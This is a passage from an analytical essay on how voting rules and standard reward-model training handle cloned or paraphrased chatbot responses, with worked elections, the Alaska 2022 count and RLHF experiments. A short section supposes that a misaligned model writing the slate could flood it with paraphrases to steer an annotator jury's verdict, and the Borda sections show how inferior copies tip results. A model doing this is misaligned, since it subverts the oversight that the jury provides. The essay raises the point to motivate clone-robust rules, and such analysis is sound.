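The vote doesn't split if every voter agrees on which paraphrase is better. Suppose A1 scores higher on care than A2 and the two are otherwise equal. More than 99% of the twentieth-century traditionalists would choose A1, because almost all of them have a positive weight on care. When q reaches 1, A1 gets all 45 votes and wins as if A2 were not there. Splitting is a risk when each wording is better in some respect and supporters disagree about which respect matters more.

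Exact copies are a special case because every juror scores them equally, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties. If it always lists the earlier copy first, that copy gets all of their supporters' votes. If it breaks each juror's tie at random, each of two copies gets about half.

Human annotators are less consistent than reward models. A common assumption, which Freedman also uses when fitting her jurors, is that a person who values responses i and j at R(i) and R(j) prefers i with probability

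exp(βR(i)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))),

where a larger β means that the person chooses the response they value more with greater reliability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two values matters. As the difference shrinks, the probability approaches one half. Even if all 45 supporters of lending slightly preferred the wording of A1, close to half of them might therefore pick A2. For the expected q to exceed 0.89, A1 would have to be the better wording by more than about 2.1/β. With β = 1 and a difference of only 0.1, the expected q is about 0.52.

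So near-identical wordings tend to divide human annotators about evenly, whereas reward models may divide in any proportion. None of the studies above measured q for paraphrases. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who showed each of 500 pairs of responses to 25 annotators and found that annotators often disagreed about which response was better. But the two responses in a pair could express quite different ideas, so the result only suggests that annotators would rarely agree unanimously on the better of two wordings.

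### When all voters share one choice model

The same formula extends from two responses to a whole slate. In a model that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, each response x has a value u(x), and a voter chooses it with probability

P(x) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)),

where the sum runs over every response y on the slate. Machine learning researchers know this function as the softmax. If all voters follow one such model with the same values, adding a paraphrase doesn't produce the reversal.

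To see this, divide the probability of A1 by the probability of B. The sum cancels, which leaves

P(A1) / P(B) = exp(u(A1) − u(B)).

A2 does not appear in this ratio, so adding it lowers the probabilities of A1 and B in the same proportion. If A1 was ahead of B, it stays ahead.

To match the original expected counts in the 100-annotator election, we can set exp(u) to 45 for A, 40 for B and 15 for C. If A2 is as good as A1, adding it raises the sum from 100 to 145, so A1 and A2 each have an expected vote share of 45/145.

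| Assumption about the voters | A1 | A2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences between the kinds of advice | 23 | 22 | 40 | 15 |
| One Luce model for everyone | 31 | 31 | 28 | 10 |

Under the Luce model, adding A2, the second wording, raises the total vote for lending from 45 to 62. Voters act as if A2 were a new kind of advice, so it takes votes from B and C as well as from A1.

Economists have a standard example of why this is implausible. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The town then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. The Luce model keeps the shares of the car and the red bus equal, so each of the three options gets a third of the commuters, which means a sixth of all commuters switch from driving to taking a bus. In reality, we would expect half to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

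The realistic prediction is that the two buses split the bus riders. The car then leads each bus by two to one, although as many people travel by bus as by car. Similarly, if A1 and A2 are two wordings of the same response and B is a different response, B beats each wording even though as many people prefer A as B.

A reversal can happen only if voters differ from one another in a way that applies to both wordings. Suppose the supporters of A, B and C each follow their own Luce model, in which exp(u) is 98 for the group's favourite and 1 for each of the other two. Without the paraphrase, A can expect 44.7 votes and B 39.8. If A2 enters with the same value as A1 in every group, A1's expected votes fall to 22.8 and B's only to 39.2. The ratio of A1 to B stays the same within each group but changes in the total, because A2 takes most of its votes from the group that supplied most of A1's.

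Votes can also split when everyone has the same underlying values. Halpern and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to adding random noise to each response's value. The Luce model for a whole slate follows if every response gets its own independent noise. But someone who is in a cautious mood, or who has misread the user's question, will probably judge A1 and A2 the same way. If the noise affects both wordings together, the voters who like lending at that moment split their votes between the two, as the bus passengers do.

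If a test of voting rules simulates annotators by drawing every ballot from one Luce model with the same values, duplicates will put B ahead of A1 only by chance, and plurality will look safer than it would with a divided jury.

### Adding clones on purpose

So far the model's repeated responses have been unintended, but someone who understands the voting rule can add clones deliberately. Berker and colleagues report that Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. They also cite work by Elkind and others showing that, for many common rules, a computer can easily work out which candidates to clone to change the result.

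Texts and AI systems are easier to duplicate than political candidates. When a group votes on drafts of a document, anyone who can submit a draft can submit a slightly edited copy of a rival's. On a leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes, someone could enter a second version of a model with slightly different fine-tuning.

With a chatbot, the model that writes the slate controls the nominations. Freedman argues that a jury limits what a misaligned model can do, because the model only proposes candidates and the jury decides between them. This protection would be weak under plurality. To get the user to refuse his brother, a model could write the case for lending twice, in wordings that appeal to different supporters. To get C elected, it could write four versions of A, three of B and one of C. If supporters divided evenly among the versions, no version of A would get more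 than 12 votes and no version of B more than 14, so C would win with 15.

The annotators would have voted sincerely in both cases. Their ballots would show little sign of manipulation, because a model that repeats itself by accident can produce the same set of responses. Freedman's main rule, instant runoff, prevents the manipulation when the extra wordings are strict clones.

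## Ranked rules: instant runoff and the Borda count

Instant runoff and the Borda count use the lower ranks that plurality ignores, but in different ways. They disagree about the loan even before anyone adds a paraphrase. Like plurality, instant runoff elects A (lending the money under a signed agreement), while Borda elects C (offering a smaller amount).

### Counting the original election

The first round of instant runoff is the same as the plurality count, so C comes last with 15 votes. The rule removes C, and because all 15 of C's supporters rank A second, A wins the second round by 60 to 40.

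Under the Borda count with three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none.

| Response | Points from first places | Points from second places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 85 | 115 |

C wins, mostly on second-place rankings. Instant runoff never counts these rankings because A and B both reach the final round, so their supporters' 85 ballots still count for their first choices.

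### Why instant runoff is independent of clones

Suppose the slate contains both wordings of A, and 23 annotators rank A1 first while 22 rank A2 first. Plurality elected B on these ballots. If eight of C's 15 supporters prefer A1 to A2, instant runoff proceeds as follows.

| Round | A1 | A2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 22 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 29 | 40 | removed |
| 3 | 60 | removed | 40 | removed |

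The votes for lending are still split in the second round, but only until the rule removes A2 and its ballots pass to A1, the next response on every one of them. If more of C's supporters had preferred A2, it would have stayed in and beaten B by the same 60 to 40.

Tideman proved in 1987 that instant runoff is independent of clones in general. In *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, Delemazure and Peters (2024) give a proof that compares a slate containing a whole set of clones with a slate containing only one of them. A candidate outside the set has the same number of first choices on both slates, since a voter who ranks it above one clone ranks it above all of them. The single clone on the shorter slate has at least as many first choices as any clone on the longer one, because it gets the votes that the others would have taken.

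If the rule removes a clone from the longer slate while other clones remain, its ballots pass to another clone, so no outside candidate gains a vote. If the rule removes an outside candidate from the longer slate, that candidate also has the fewest votes on the shorter slate, so the rule removes it there too. Eventually only one clone is left on the longer slate. The two elections then differ only in that clone's name, so they have the same result.

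Counting in rounds does not by itself make a rule independent of clones. Baldwin's rule, like instant runoff, removes one candidate at a time, but it picks the one with the lowest Borda score. Delemazure and Peters cite a 2014 proof by Freeman, Brill and Conitzer that instant runoff is the only rule of this type that is independent of clones, if we treat the order of elimination as the group's ranking.

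The guarantee doesn't cover which clone wins. Suppose all 40 supporters of B prefer A2's wording to A1's. Their ballots stay with B throughout, so A1 still wins, although 69 of the 100 annotators prefer A2. Berker and colleagues give a similar 12-voter election in which instant runoff elects a clone that nine voters rank below the other clone.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to approximate clones when the slate has four or more candidates. Delemazure constructs elections that show this, and one version has 101 voters:

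| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | a | b | c | d |
| 24 | b | a | c | d |
| 24 | d | a | b | c |
| 25 | c | d | a | b |
| 2 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | b | d | a | c |

Only the last four voters keep a and b from being strict clones. With all four candidates running, d is eliminated first with 24 votes and a wins. If we remove either a or b, c is eliminated first, its votes pass to d, and d beats the remaining near-clone by 51 to 50. The position that a and b share therefore wins only when both run, which is the opposite of vote splitting. We can make the share of voters who separate a and b as small as we like by enlarging the other groups.

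### Ties and parallel universes

Instant runoff also needs a way to break ties for last place. If seven of C's supporters had preferred A1 instead of eight, A1 and A2 would have had 30 votes each in the second round. The advice would be the same whichever of them the rule removed. But suppose 40 annotators rank A, C, B, another 30 rank B, C, A and the other 30 rank C, A, B, so that B and C tie for last. If the rule removes C, A beats B by 70 to 30, but if it removes B, C beats A by 60 to 40.

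Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, call the literature "surprisingly vague" about how to break such ties. The obvious method is to favour whichever response comes first in a fixed list, but this can violate independence of clones. Suppose 50 annotators favour lending, 50 favour refusing, and the list runs A1, B, A2. Without A2, A1 ties with B and wins because it comes first. If A2 is added and 26 of the annotators who favour lending prefer it to A1, the rule removes A1, leaving A2 and B tied at 50 votes each. B then wins because it comes before A2, so adding a paraphrase has changed the advice from lending to refusing.

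Parallel-universe tie-breaking, which Freedman uses for her jury, follows every possible way of breaking each tie. A candidate is a winner if it wins in at least one branch. In the 50 to 50 election, this method returns a tie between lending and refusing, with or without the paraphrase. The proof by Delemazure and Peters covers instant runoff with this method. According to Berker and colleagues, however, ranked pairs is not independent of clones when ties are broken this way, though it is when they are broken using one voter's ranking.

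A chatbot still has to give one reply, and choosing at random among the tied winners can restore the clones' influence. If lending's 50 supporters divide 25 to 25, the winners are A1, A2 and B, so a chatbot that picks among them with equal probability would advise lending two times out of three. Without A2, the chance would be one half. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) extends the requirement to such cases, so that removing a clone must not change the probability that some member of the clone set wins. An equal draw among the winners fails this test. Breaking each tie at random during the count passes it here, because one wording is eliminated and the other then has an even chance against B.

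Finding every winner across the branches can take a long time. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large slate. Delemazure and Peters cite an algorithm whose running time is proportional to 2ᵐ·n·m² for m candidates and n voters. With 100 annotators, ten responses take about ten million steps, which a computer can do quickly, but 40 responses take more than 10¹⁷.

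### Eliminating a broadly acceptable response

Instant runoff eliminates C first, even though C is the Condorcet winner. The rule can eliminate a response that many people rank second before counting those second choices.

Independence of clones doesn't prevent this. A and C are strict clones in the original election, and instant runoff correctly elects one of them, since their combined support beats B's by 60 to 40. But it elects A, which is the wrong choice for the 55 annotators who prefer C to A.

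The same thing happened in Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstruct the count from the ballots. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first choices. Of the two Republicans, Sarah Palin had 58,973 and Nick Begich had 53,810. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. Yet voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and Begich to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Without Palin, who lost to each rival head to head, Begich would have won.

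If we count these ballots by Borda, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, Begich wins with 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717 and Palin's 149,644, though voters might have filled in their ballots differently under that rule. Other methods that take broad support into account would not necessarily elect Begich. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimates that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting.

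Instant runoff has rarely missed a Condorcet winner in American politics. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other US election in which it had, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. This rarity is weak evidence about chatbots, because a language model can easily write a compromise that many people rank second and few rank first.

### When more support makes the winner lose

Instant runoff is not monotone, so a response can lose because some annotators rank it higher. Suppose the annotators hold the same three rankings as in the original election, but in different numbers.

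| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | A | C | B |
| 32 | B | C | A |
| 30 | C | A | B |

The rule removes C, and A beats B by 68 to 32. Now suppose three of B's supporters change their ranking to A, B, C. A has 41 first choices, C has 30 and B has 29, so the rule removes B instead. B's remaining ballots pass to C, which beats A by 59 to 41. A lost because three annotators moved it from last place to first, which eliminated B and left A facing C.

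Alaska's ballots have the same property. Graham-Squire and McCune show that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated first and Peltola would have lost to Begich. Some voters could also have got a better result by not voting. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Begich would have beaten Peltola.

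*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) describes an earlier study of 35 elections without a majority favourite, in which only one winner could have lost by gaining support. Such failures are more common in close elections, and *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites work that found them in 33% of extremely close ones. With a jury like Freedman's, which she updates as people's values change, a shift in opinion towards a response could occasionally remove it from the chatbot's answers.

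### How Borda rewards extra clones

The Borda count is monotone because moving a candidate up a ballot can only add to its points and take points from others. Its weakness is that a candidate gets points for beating its own clones.

Suppose we add A2 to the original slate and h of the 100 annotators prefer A1 to A2. A1 keeps the 105 points that A earned against B and C, and gains h more from its contest with A2. C gains a point from each of the 55 annotators who prefer it to lending, which raises its total from 115 to 170. B rises from 80 to 120 in the same way. The scores are therefore:

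- A1: 105 + h
- A2: 205 − h
- B: 120
- C: 170

If the annotators divide evenly over the wording, A1 and A2 each score 155 and C still wins with 170. But if every annotator prefers A1 to A2, perhaps because A2 is clumsily written, A1 scores 205 and beats C. Nobody ranks A2 first, but adding it changes the winning advice from offering a smaller amount to lending the full sum. Plurality still elects A1 with 45 votes.

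This can happen without unanimous agreement. A1 wins if at least 66 annotators prefer it to A2, and A2 wins if at most 34 do.

| Slate | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A, 45 to 40 | A, 60 to 40 | C, 115 to 105 |
| A2 added, annotators divided over the wording | B, 40 to 23 | A1, 60 to 40 | C, 170 to 155 |
| A2 added, everyone prefers A1 | A1, 45 to 40 | A1, 60 to 40 | A1, 205 to 170 |

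Clones hurt a position under plurality when annotators disagree about which is best, and help it under Borda when annotators agree on their order. Instant runoff elects a version of A in all three rows, so it is the most stable of the three rules here, though 55 annotators prefer C.

Which problem is more likely depends on the voters. If human annotators divide about evenly between near-identical wordings, plurality elects B, while Borda's winner stays the same. The paraphrase changes Borda's winner but not plurality's if a jury of reward models agrees on the better wording.

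A model that writes the slate could exploit this by adding a worse version of one response to help that response win. Suppose we replace A2 with B2, a poor copy of the advice to refuse, and every annotator prefers the original, B1. B1 now wins with 180 points, against 175 for C and 165 for A, although A and C each beat it head to head by 60 to 40.

Borda can never elect a candidate that loses every pairwise contest, because that candidate's score is below average. This protection no longer applies to B1 once the poor copy is added, because B1 beats the copy by 100 to 0. Enough copies can overturn almost any majority. If 90 annotators prefer A to B and 10 prefer B to A, adding nine inferior copies of B gives B 910 points and A 900.

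This weakness is relevant beyond explicit elections, because standard reward-model training can reproduce the Borda ranking without anyone having chosen the rule.

### What each rule asks of voters

Unlike plurality, instant runoff and Borda need voters to rank the candidates, which can be a burden when the voters are people. Australia, which elects its House of Representatives by instant runoff, rejects ballots that don't rank every candidate. Delemazure and Peters report that 20% of voters in the 2022 federal election had to rank ten or more candidates. In the 1983 Senate election, voters in New South Wales had to rank 62 candidates, and 11.1% of ballots were invalid.

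If annotators may rank only some of the responses, instant runoff sets a ballot aside once it has eliminated every response the annotator ranked. In Alaska, 11,290 of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else, so their ballots did not count in the final round. Peltola's margin in that round was 5,240 votes.

The Borda count needs a way to score candidates that a voter leaves unranked. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) compares five versions of the rule that differ in how they treat partial ballots or how many points they give each rank. It tests them on 421 US elections held between 2004 and 2023. Depending on the version, Borda rarely or never failed to elect a candidate whom a majority ranked first.

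Borda results also depend on how carefully voters rank the responses they dislike. In the election where everyone prefers A1, the 40 annotators who want the user to refuse put the two wordings of lending in their last two places. If all 40 reversed that order, A1 would fall from 205 points to 165 and C would win with 170. Instant runoff never uses those places, because B stays in the race until the last round. Similarly, if a fitted reward model mistakenly reverses two neighbouring responses, the error always moves one Borda point from one to the other. Under instant runoff, the error has no effect unless the count reaches that part of the ballot while both responses are still in the race.

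Some annotators may have no preference between two responses. Delemazure and Peters propose a version of instant runoff that accepts equal ranks and gives a full vote to each of a ballot's top-ranked candidates in every round. They prove that it remains independent of clones. Dividing one vote among the tied candidates can violate this property. If an annotator ranks A and B equal first, each gets half a vote, but adding a copy of A at the same rank cuts B's share to a third.

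The rules also give voters different reasons to misreport their rankings. In the original election, 31 of B's supporters would have to vote for C to stop A under plurality. Under instant runoff, 13 are enough if they rank C first, since B would then be eliminated before C, and B's remaining votes would elect C. Under Borda, 11 of A's supporters can elect A by ranking C last, which lowers C to 104 points against A's 105. The same change would achieve nothing under instant runoff, which never uses the rankings below A on those ballots.

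In Fox and Bruyns's data, voters could benefit more often under the Borda versions than under instant runoff by leaving candidates off the ballot or by ranking a compromise above their favourite. They regard this as the trade-off for avoiding failures of monotonicity.

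## Pairwise rules and the reward models that resemble them

Copeland's rule needs only pooled pairwise comparisons and gives each response one point for every majority contest it wins. In the original election, C (offering a smaller amount) wins with two points, ahead of A (lending the money under a signed agreement) with one and B (refusing) with none. If A appears in two wordings, C beats each of them by 55 to 45 and wins with three points. C wins whether the annotators divide over the wording, in which case plurality elected B, or all prefer A1, in which case Borda elected A1.

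C still wins when its rivals are copied because it is the Condorcet winner and beats each copy too. If C itself came in several wordings, each would beat every response that is not a version of C, so one of them would win. Strict clones can therefore change the advice under Copeland's rule only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Clones in a cycle

If the 45 supporters of A rank B second and C last, the majorities form the cycle we saw earlier: A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 85 to 15, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Each response wins one contest, so all three tie under Copeland's rule.

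Now add a second wording of A, and suppose that most annotators prefer A1 to A2.

| Response | Beats, with one wording of A | Beats, with two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| A, later A1 | B | B and A2 |
| A2 | not on the slate | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | A | A1 and A2 |

A1 and C now tie for first place with two wins each, and B is no longer a joint winner. Nobody changed their mind about refusing the loan, so Copeland's rule is not independent of clones.

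C gained from the extra wording of A because it beats both A1 and A2. If the annotators had split evenly between A1 and A2, neither would have won that contest, and C would have been the only winner. Copies of a response can help any rival that beats it, so someone who wanted C to win this election could add copies of A.

### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Copeland's rule treats an 85 to 15 victory and a 55 to 45 victory alike. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method account for the size of each majority, and both elect A from this cycle.

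Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over C and then A over B. It skips C over A, which would form a cycle with the other two. No accepted majority ranks another candidate above A, so A wins.

Schulze's method compares chains of victories. The margin of a victory is the winner's votes minus the loser's, which gives 20 for A over B, 70 for B over C and 10 for C over A. A chain's strength is its smallest margin. The strongest chain from A to B is the direct victory, with strength 20. The chain from B to A runs through C and has strength 10. The strongest chain from A to C runs through B and has strength 20, and the chain from C to A has strength 10. A wins because no rival has a stronger chain to A than A has to that rival.

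Adding a second wording of A doesn't change the advice under either rule. A1 and A2 have the same margins against B and C as A had, so ranked pairs again accepts their victories over B and skips C's victories over them. Schulze's chains between these two wordings and the other two responses are also as strong as before.

When majorities have equal margins, the order in which ranked pairs takes them can decide the winner. Clones always produce equal margins, since every clone has the same margin against a given outsider. If ranked pairs accepts every winner from every possible order, it loses its independence of clones and its winners become NP-hard to compute. Using one fixed voter's ranking to settle all ties preserves independence of clones and keeps the count fast, but gives that voter more influence than the others. If the rule instead elects every candidate who wins with some voter as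 the tie-breaker, it treats voters equally and, as Berker and colleagues show, remains independent of clones.

Malanowski's bachelor's thesis, *Conquering the Multiverse* (2024), studies a close relative called River, which also skips a majority if an earlier accepted one already placed another candidate directly above the loser. With this extra condition, every candidate that wins under at least one tie-breaking order can be found in polynomial time.

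### Which clone wins

Schulze's method protects the advice but can fail to choose the more popular wording. Suppose 52 annotators in the cycle prefer A1 to A2 and 48 prefer A2 to A1, a margin of 4. If these were the only two candidates, A1 would win. On the full slate, A2 has a chain to A1 through B and C with strength 10, and A1 has an equally strong chain to A2. Both chains are stronger than A1's direct victory, so the two wordings tie.

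This violates composition consistency, the requirement that a rule choose the best clone from the best set of clones. Ranked pairs elects A1 alone, because it accepts the 52 to 48 majority after considering the larger ones. Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs is composition-consistent if one fixed voter breaks ties, but not if it elects every candidate who wins with at least one voter as the tie-breaker. Instant runoff, Schulze's method and Split Cycle fail the requirement.

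Which clone wins matters when the clones differ in substance. Berker and colleagues suggest this is one reason American parties still hold primaries for elections decided by instant runoff. Extra candidates wouldn't make the party lose the seat, but they could change which of its candidates wins it.

The same paper shows how to make any rule composition-consistent if it treats all candidates alike. The procedure arranges the clone sets in a tree, since one set can contain another. It applies the rule to the largest sets first, then to the members of the winning set, and continues down to a single response. In the original election, A and C form a clone set. Under plurality, that set beats B by 60 to 40, and then C beats A by 55 to 45. The procedure therefore elects C, the Condorcet winner, whereas plain plurality elected A.

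However, the result depends on A and C being strict clones. If just one of A's supporters ranked B second, A and C would no longer be clones and plurality would elect A again, with 45 votes. The procedure can also make a monotonic rule non-monotonic, because moving a response up on one ballot may break up a clone set.

### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any rule that picks a single response has to overrule one of them. A maximal lottery instead assigns each response a probability. Write M(x, y) for the margin of x over y, which is negative if y wins. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

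Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. In other words, if a random annotator compares a response drawn from p with one drawn from q, the annotator is at least as likely to prefer the first. A computer can find such a lottery quickly by linear programming.

A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so C wins the original election with certainty. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the cycle above gives A 70%, B 10% and C 20%. B loses to A by 20 and C beats A by 10, so the expected margin against A is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.2 × 10 = 0. It is also zero against B and C.

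If we add A2 and most annotators prefer A1 to it, A1 gets the whole 70% and the other probabilities stay the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends these lotteries for chatbots partly because they resist clones in this way. Halpern and colleagues confirm this resistance for exact clones but warn that approximate clones can shift the lottery, however similar they are.

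The 101-voter election in Delemazure's impossibility proof is an example. In it, a and b would be strict clones if not for one voter, and a beats both b and c by 51 to 50, so the lottery gives all the probability to a. If we remove a, all the probability goes to c rather than to a's near-clone b, because c beats b by 51 to 50. The same happens in a larger electorate divided in the same way.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that maximal lotteries give majorities too much. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the lottery always returns A, which they consider unfair to the minority. They would rather have the chatbot give A 60% of the time and B 40%. But matching probabilities to pairwise preferences brings back the problem with clones. If A comes in two equally popular wordings, each must be 1.5 times as likely as B, which raises A's total from 60% to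 75%.

### Why a standard reward model ranks by Borda

Let r(x) be the score that a reward model gives response x. In standard training, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. We can write that model's chance that someone prefers x to y as σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who actually prefer x to y. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each response can have any score, the fit minimises

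−Σ P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

At the minimum, a tiny change in r(x) makes no difference to this sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response x,

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x, y),

where both sums run over the other responses y. The right side is the Borda score of x divided by the number of annotators. The left side is the total that the model predicts, and it increases with r(x). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore get a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

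For the original election, the fitted scores are about 0.20 for C, 0.07 for A and −0.27 for B.

| Contest | Share of annotators | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 58.4% |
| C over A | 55% | 53.4% |
| C over B | 60% | 61.6% |

The fit is wrong by 1.6 percentage points on every pair, but the errors cancel in each response's total. C's predicted shares add up to 115%, A's to 105% and B's to 80%, matching their Borda scores of 115, 105 and 80.

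Further training can turn these small differences into large ones. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, this training multiplies the original model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where a larger β means stronger training. C's factor is 1.14 times A's when β is 1, but 15 times A's when β is 20.

Since the fit follows Borda, it also rewards a response for beating its own inferior clones. An experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues happens to show this. They trained Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. Two fifths of the population ranked red first, green second and blue last, and the other three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green last. When the dataset contained only red and blue, the model trained by standard RLHF almost always answered blue, the majority's choice.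 When green was included, it almost always answered red.

The experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives, but red and green are also strict clones on these ballots, and every voter prefers red to green. Green therefore corresponds to the clumsy paraphrase. In a group of five voters, including green gives red 7 Borda points and blue 6.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second copy of the model towards the maximal lottery, and it answered blue in both cases. Their method belongs to a family called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any competing model, without fitting scores. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, this copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard one settled on green. One-word answers from a small model are weak evidence of how a large chatbot would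 behave, but the results agree with the theory.

The link to Borda assumes that each response can have its own score. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, which lets them score new responses but can make the ranking worse than Borda's. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The Borda count always ranks such a pair correctly, but the reward model has to use one set of weights for all comparisons, and the comparisons that dominate the fit can put the pair in the wrong order.

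### Majority labels and Copeland's ranking

If a developer keeps only the majority label on each pair, P(x, y) becomes 1 when most annotators prefer x and 0 when most prefer y. The right side of the equation above then counts the contests that x wins. Xiao and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks responses by their Copeland scores.

This small change to the data can change the winner. When the slate contains A1 and a second wording of the same answer that everyone likes less, an ordinary fit gives A1 the highest reward, as Borda does, while a fit to majority labels gives C the highest reward.

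C wins every label in the original election, so raising its score always improves the fit, and no finite score is best. Developers therefore have to penalise large scores or stop training early.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest why RLHF works well in practice despite Borda's failings. They assume that one annotator labels each pair, since using two would double the cost. Every share is then 0 or 1, so the fit follows Copeland's rule, and a response that wins all of its comparisons gets the highest reward.

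But a single label is a poor guide to what most annotators think. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the original election. C wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%. A wins both with probability 27%, and B, the Condorcet loser, with probability 16%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. When one candidate wins both of its comparisons, the fit reliably finds it, but that candidate is A or B in 43% of all cases.

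### Giving crowded answers less weight

In the original election, adding a second wording of A doesn't change Borda's winner if annotators are evenly divided between the two wordings. Added wordings can change the winner more easily when there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the slate contains several wordings of A, with annotators evenly divided between any two of them.

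| Wordings of A | Borda score of each | B | C | Winning advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 125 | 70 | Refuse |
| 4 | 255 | 245 | 235 | Lend under a signed agreement |
| 9 | 505 | 445 | 510 | Offer a smaller amount |

A standard reward model would favour any one of three kinds of advice, depending on how often the language model had written one of them. When lending makes up most of the slate, a response's total depends mainly on how well it does against lending, and C does best against it.

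Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a requirement that rules this out. They represent each response as a point in space, usually by its embedding, so that similar responses lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every slate and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

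- The new response and the one it resembles get rewards that differ by at most δ.
- The reward of every response already on the slate changes by at most δ.

The requirement applies to datasets that reflect the population's true shares, so it doesn't cover changes due to chance. It is stricter than independence of clones in one respect, because it protects all the rewards, not only the winner. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit doesn't meet it.

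Their alternative gives each response x a weight w(x), the share of the whole space that lies closer to x than to any other response on the slate. The weighted fit minimises

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the second term keeps the scores finite. Responses in a crowded region have to share its weight. In an example with three points at corners of a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth point close to one of the corners that had 0.375 leaves that corner with 0.025 and gives the new point 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the corner had alone, and the weights of the other two points fall slightly.

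The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted win rate, where each win counts in proportion to the weight of the response beaten. If lending, refusing and offering less each keep a third of the weight, B has the highest rate in the cycle no matter how many wordings of A there are. The weighted and standard fits are the same when the responses are spread evenly over the space.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided each annotator's valuation changes only gradually as the text changes. The proof doesn't cover a small edit that everyone dislikes. Suppose the original election gains a second wording of A that all 100 annotators rank below A1, and the two wordings share lending's third of the weight equally. If we count a response as half a win against itself, C has a weighted win rate of 55% before and after the addition. Lending had 52%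 with one wording, but A1 now has 60% because it beats the second wording. The highest reward moves from C to A1, as it does under the standard fit.

The method also depends on the embedding and the choice of space. Red and green were clones on the ballots, but the weights would reflect that only if their embeddings were close.

### The Paris case study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on a single request to describe Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, each focused on romance, art or food. It also simulated the annotators, who belonged to three groups with different interests.

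| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on randomly chosen topics. The second was the same size but added a fourth topic, restaurants, as an approximate clone of food. The researchers trained small neural networks on the embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards were roughly the same in both.

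The Borda count predicts the standard fit's result. Per 100 annotators, romance scores 110, art 100 and food 90. In the second dataset, if the annotators are evenly divided between food and restaurants, art scores 170, romance 150, and food and restaurants 140 each. Art gains the most because it beats food by 70 to 30 and now beats restaurants by the same margin.

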